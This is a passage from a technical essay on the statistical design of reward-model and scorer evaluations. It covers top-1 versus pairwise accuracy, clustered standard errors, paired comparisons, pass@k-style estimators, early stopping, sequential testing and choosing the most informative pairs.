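Suppose two scorers have pairwise accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99. The evaluator tests each on 1,000 questions with nine distractors, which takes 10,000 scorings because the correct answer needs one too. The same number of scorings would cover 5,000 separate pairs. The table gives the true difference in standard errors, if each scorer gets its own random set of questions:

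| Spread of difficulty | 1,000 questions, top-1 | 1,000 questions, all-pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Normal model | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Each question always won or always lost | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

If all questions are equally hard, every comparison adds new information, and nine distractors per question work better than separate pairs. At the other extreme, the result against the first distractor determines the results against the other eight, so they add nothing. The test with nine distractors then has a 45% chance of finding a significant difference, compared with 98% for the 5,000 pairs. Under the normal model, the three designs are about equally good.

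The 5,000 pairs give 4.1 in every row because each question has only one comparison. They are therefore the safer choice when questions are free and the spread of difficulty is unknown. If questions are expensive, 5,000 may be unaffordable.

### Larger gaps are not always clearer

When all questions are equally hard, the two scorers get 83.4% and 91.4% on top-1 accuracy, a gap of 8 points, compared with 1 point on all-pairs accuracy. But the standard error of the gap also grows, from 0.18 points to 1.48, so the evaluator is no more certain which scorer is better. As with RMB's lists, a wider spread of scores does not by itself give the test more statistical power.

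For weaker scorers, top-1 accuracy can discard most of the information. If two scorers have pairwise accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7 and all questions are equally hard, their top-1 accuracies against nine distractors are only 1% and 4%. Computed from the same scores, the difference between them is 4.3 standard errors in top-1 accuracy and 14.1 in all-pairs accuracy.

However, pairs can't reveal a difference that exists only on longer lists. In an earlier example, scorer A beat scorer B 0.90 to 0.88 on pairs but lost 0.39 to 0.80 against nine distractors. More pairs would only make an evaluator more confident that A is better. A test with high power for pairwise accuracy may also be a poor guide to performance in use. For example, Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of responses, tests with more responses per question usually predicted optimization results better than tests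 with more questions.

### Getting the error bars right

A common mistake is to treat every comparison as independent. With 1,000 questions, nine distractors each, p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.22, this gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points for the 9,000 comparisons, but the true figure is 0.53. The evaluator can get the correct figure by averaging the comparisons on each question, then calculating the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

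The same applies to groups of related questions. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Reward-model tests can also have such groups, as in Zhou and Li's benchmark, where four prompts share the same four responses, so those prompts belong in one cluster.

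Another method is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters instead of single results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formulas to more than two models.

The correction can be large. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), language models edited code for 36 tasks, 13 times each. Depending on the model and the outcome, the 13 repetitions were equivalent to between about 1 and 5.4 independent ones. According to the paper, more tasks would have raised the study's statistical power, but more repetitions would not. Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking of 16 coding models when they used clustered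 intervals.

Comparing many scorers also creates more chances for a false positive. A ranking of nine models involves 36 comparisons. After correcting for this, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in a published MMLU table were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. This may overstate the problem, because results couldn't be matched question by question when only total scores were public.

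### Test both scorers on the same items

Matching the scorers' results pair by pair can increase power without adding data. Suppose both scorers in the earlier example rate the same 5,000 pairs, and the weaker one gets 100 wrong and the stronger one 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, they share about one, and the difference is still 4.1 standard errors. If they share 40 mistakes, they differ on only 70 pairs. The stronger one is right on 60 of these and the weaker one on 10, so the difference is 50/√70, or 6.0 standard errors.

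Scorers often do badly on the same questions, so testing them on the same set will probably reduce the number of questions needed. In Miller's example, the reduction is a third for two models whose question scores have a correlation of 0.5. Using the same distractors too helps further if both scorers give high scores to some of the same ones.

This also reduces labeling. A pair on which both scorers prefer the same answer can't affect the difference in their accuracy, whichever answer is right. So the evaluator can run both scorers on unlabeled pairs and have people judge only the disagreements, which in this example means 70 pairs instead of 5,000. This gives the exact difference in accuracy on the 5,000 pairs, but not the accuracy of either scorer.

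### Score once, test many list lengths

An evaluator who has scored a pool of distractors can estimate top-1 accuracy for any smaller number K by counting the sets of K distractors that the correct answer would beat.

Researchers who test code-writing models use a closely related formula. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), it comes from the paper on Codex, an early model of this kind. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is

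$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain only failures. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the researchers sampled many attempts once and then calculated pass@k for a range of k from the same data.

Top-1 accuracy requires the correct answer to win all K comparisons, so it corresponds to the chance that all k attempts succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) traces that measure, written pass^k, to τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that counting sets gives the right value on average. With m distractors there are $\binom{m}{K}$ sets of K, and the correct answer beats each one with probability $U^K$, so it beats an expected $\binom{m}{K}U^K$ sets. Dividing by the number of sets gives $U^K$.

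Suppose the correct answer beats eight of nine distractors. The estimated chance that it ranks first is then 0.89 against one distractor, 0.67 against three and 0 against all nine. Using the whole pool also makes the estimate for three distractors more precise. For a question with U = 0.9, the variance due to the choice of distractors is less than a third of what a single set of three would give, which is slightly better than dividing the nine into three separate sets. The variation between questions stays the same.

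*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a theorem of Kolmogorov to explain why the method fails for lists longer than the pool. From m independent hits and misses, an evaluator can estimate without bias only polynomials in U of degree m or less, and $U^K$ has degree K. An evaluator who may later want results for 15 distractors therefore needs to collect at least 15 now.

### Stop when a distractor wins

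If top-1 accuracy is the only result needed, the evaluator can score the distractors one at a time and stop as soon as one outscores the correct answer. The question is already a failure, so the final accuracy is exactly the same. The average number of distractors scored per question is

$$\frac{1-U^K}{1-U}.$$

With nine distractors, the average number of comparisons is 2.0 if U is 0.5, 6.1 if U is 0.9 and 8.3 if U is 0.98. Early stopping therefore saves a lot on hard questions and very little on easy ones. It saves more on long lists, since with 99 distractors and U = 0.9 the average is still only 10.

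If the order is random, the results also give top-1 accuracy for shorter lists. If the fifth distractor is the first to win, the question counts as a success for K up to four and a failure for larger K. But the share of comparisons won no longer fairly estimates pairwise accuracy, because each failed question ends on a loss. For a question with U = 0.9 and nine distractors, that share averages 0.77. The evaluator can still get a fair estimate by using only the first comparison on each question.

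Stopping the whole test once one scorer is ahead is riskier. The 1.96 cutoff assumes a single check at the end, and repeated checks make a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe a test that allows checking at any time, and an evaluator can adapt it to compare two scorers. The evaluator starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λD after each question. Here D is the share of distractors that scorer B ranks below the correct answer, minus the same share for scorer A, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If B is no better than A on average, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator can stop at 20 and conclude that B is better.

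The evaluator must update the number once per question, not once per distractor. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME competition math problems, where the model gave its leading answer less than half the time on average. When they ran the test separately on repeated answers to each problem, it reached the threshold on 24% of the problems, which would be misleading as evidence about the model's average behavior. When they counted one result per problem, the test never reached the threshold.

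### Choose the most informative pairs

A pilot can also show which questions would benefit most from extra distractors. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes testing every question a few times and then taking more samples for those with the most variable results. The best number of distractors per question is proportional to √(U(1 − U)), so a question with U = 0.5 should get five times as many as one with U = 0.99.

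This suits all-pairs accuracy but can work badly for top-1 accuracy on long lists. A correct answer with U = 0.9 beats all of its first three distractors 73% of the time. Its results then show no variation, so it gets no more distractors, including any that would beat it. Li and colleagues' method for recommender systems, described earlier, instead samples more items only when the correct one still ranks first.

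In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had ten reward models score them all. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response in each pair was better. This took 450 judgments, whereas judging every pair of responses to the same prompt would have taken 10,000.

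The rankings barely changed over five runs with new prompts and responses, while rankings from randomly chosen pairs varied much more. Claude agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 94.5% of 200 sampled pairs. The method reduces only the judging work, because every reward model still has to score all 5,000 responses.

The resulting order was very different from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leaders there, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its contested pairs. This result on new prompts fits Land and Bikel's suspicions about the model's high benchmark scores. But the pairs are the most extreme disagreements, so the 24.9% is not an estimate of the model's ordinary accuracy. Two reward models that agree on 99% of pairs could get very different scores on the remaining 1%. The method also rescales each reward model's scores using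 its highest and lowest scores, so a single extreme score can change which disagreements look largest.
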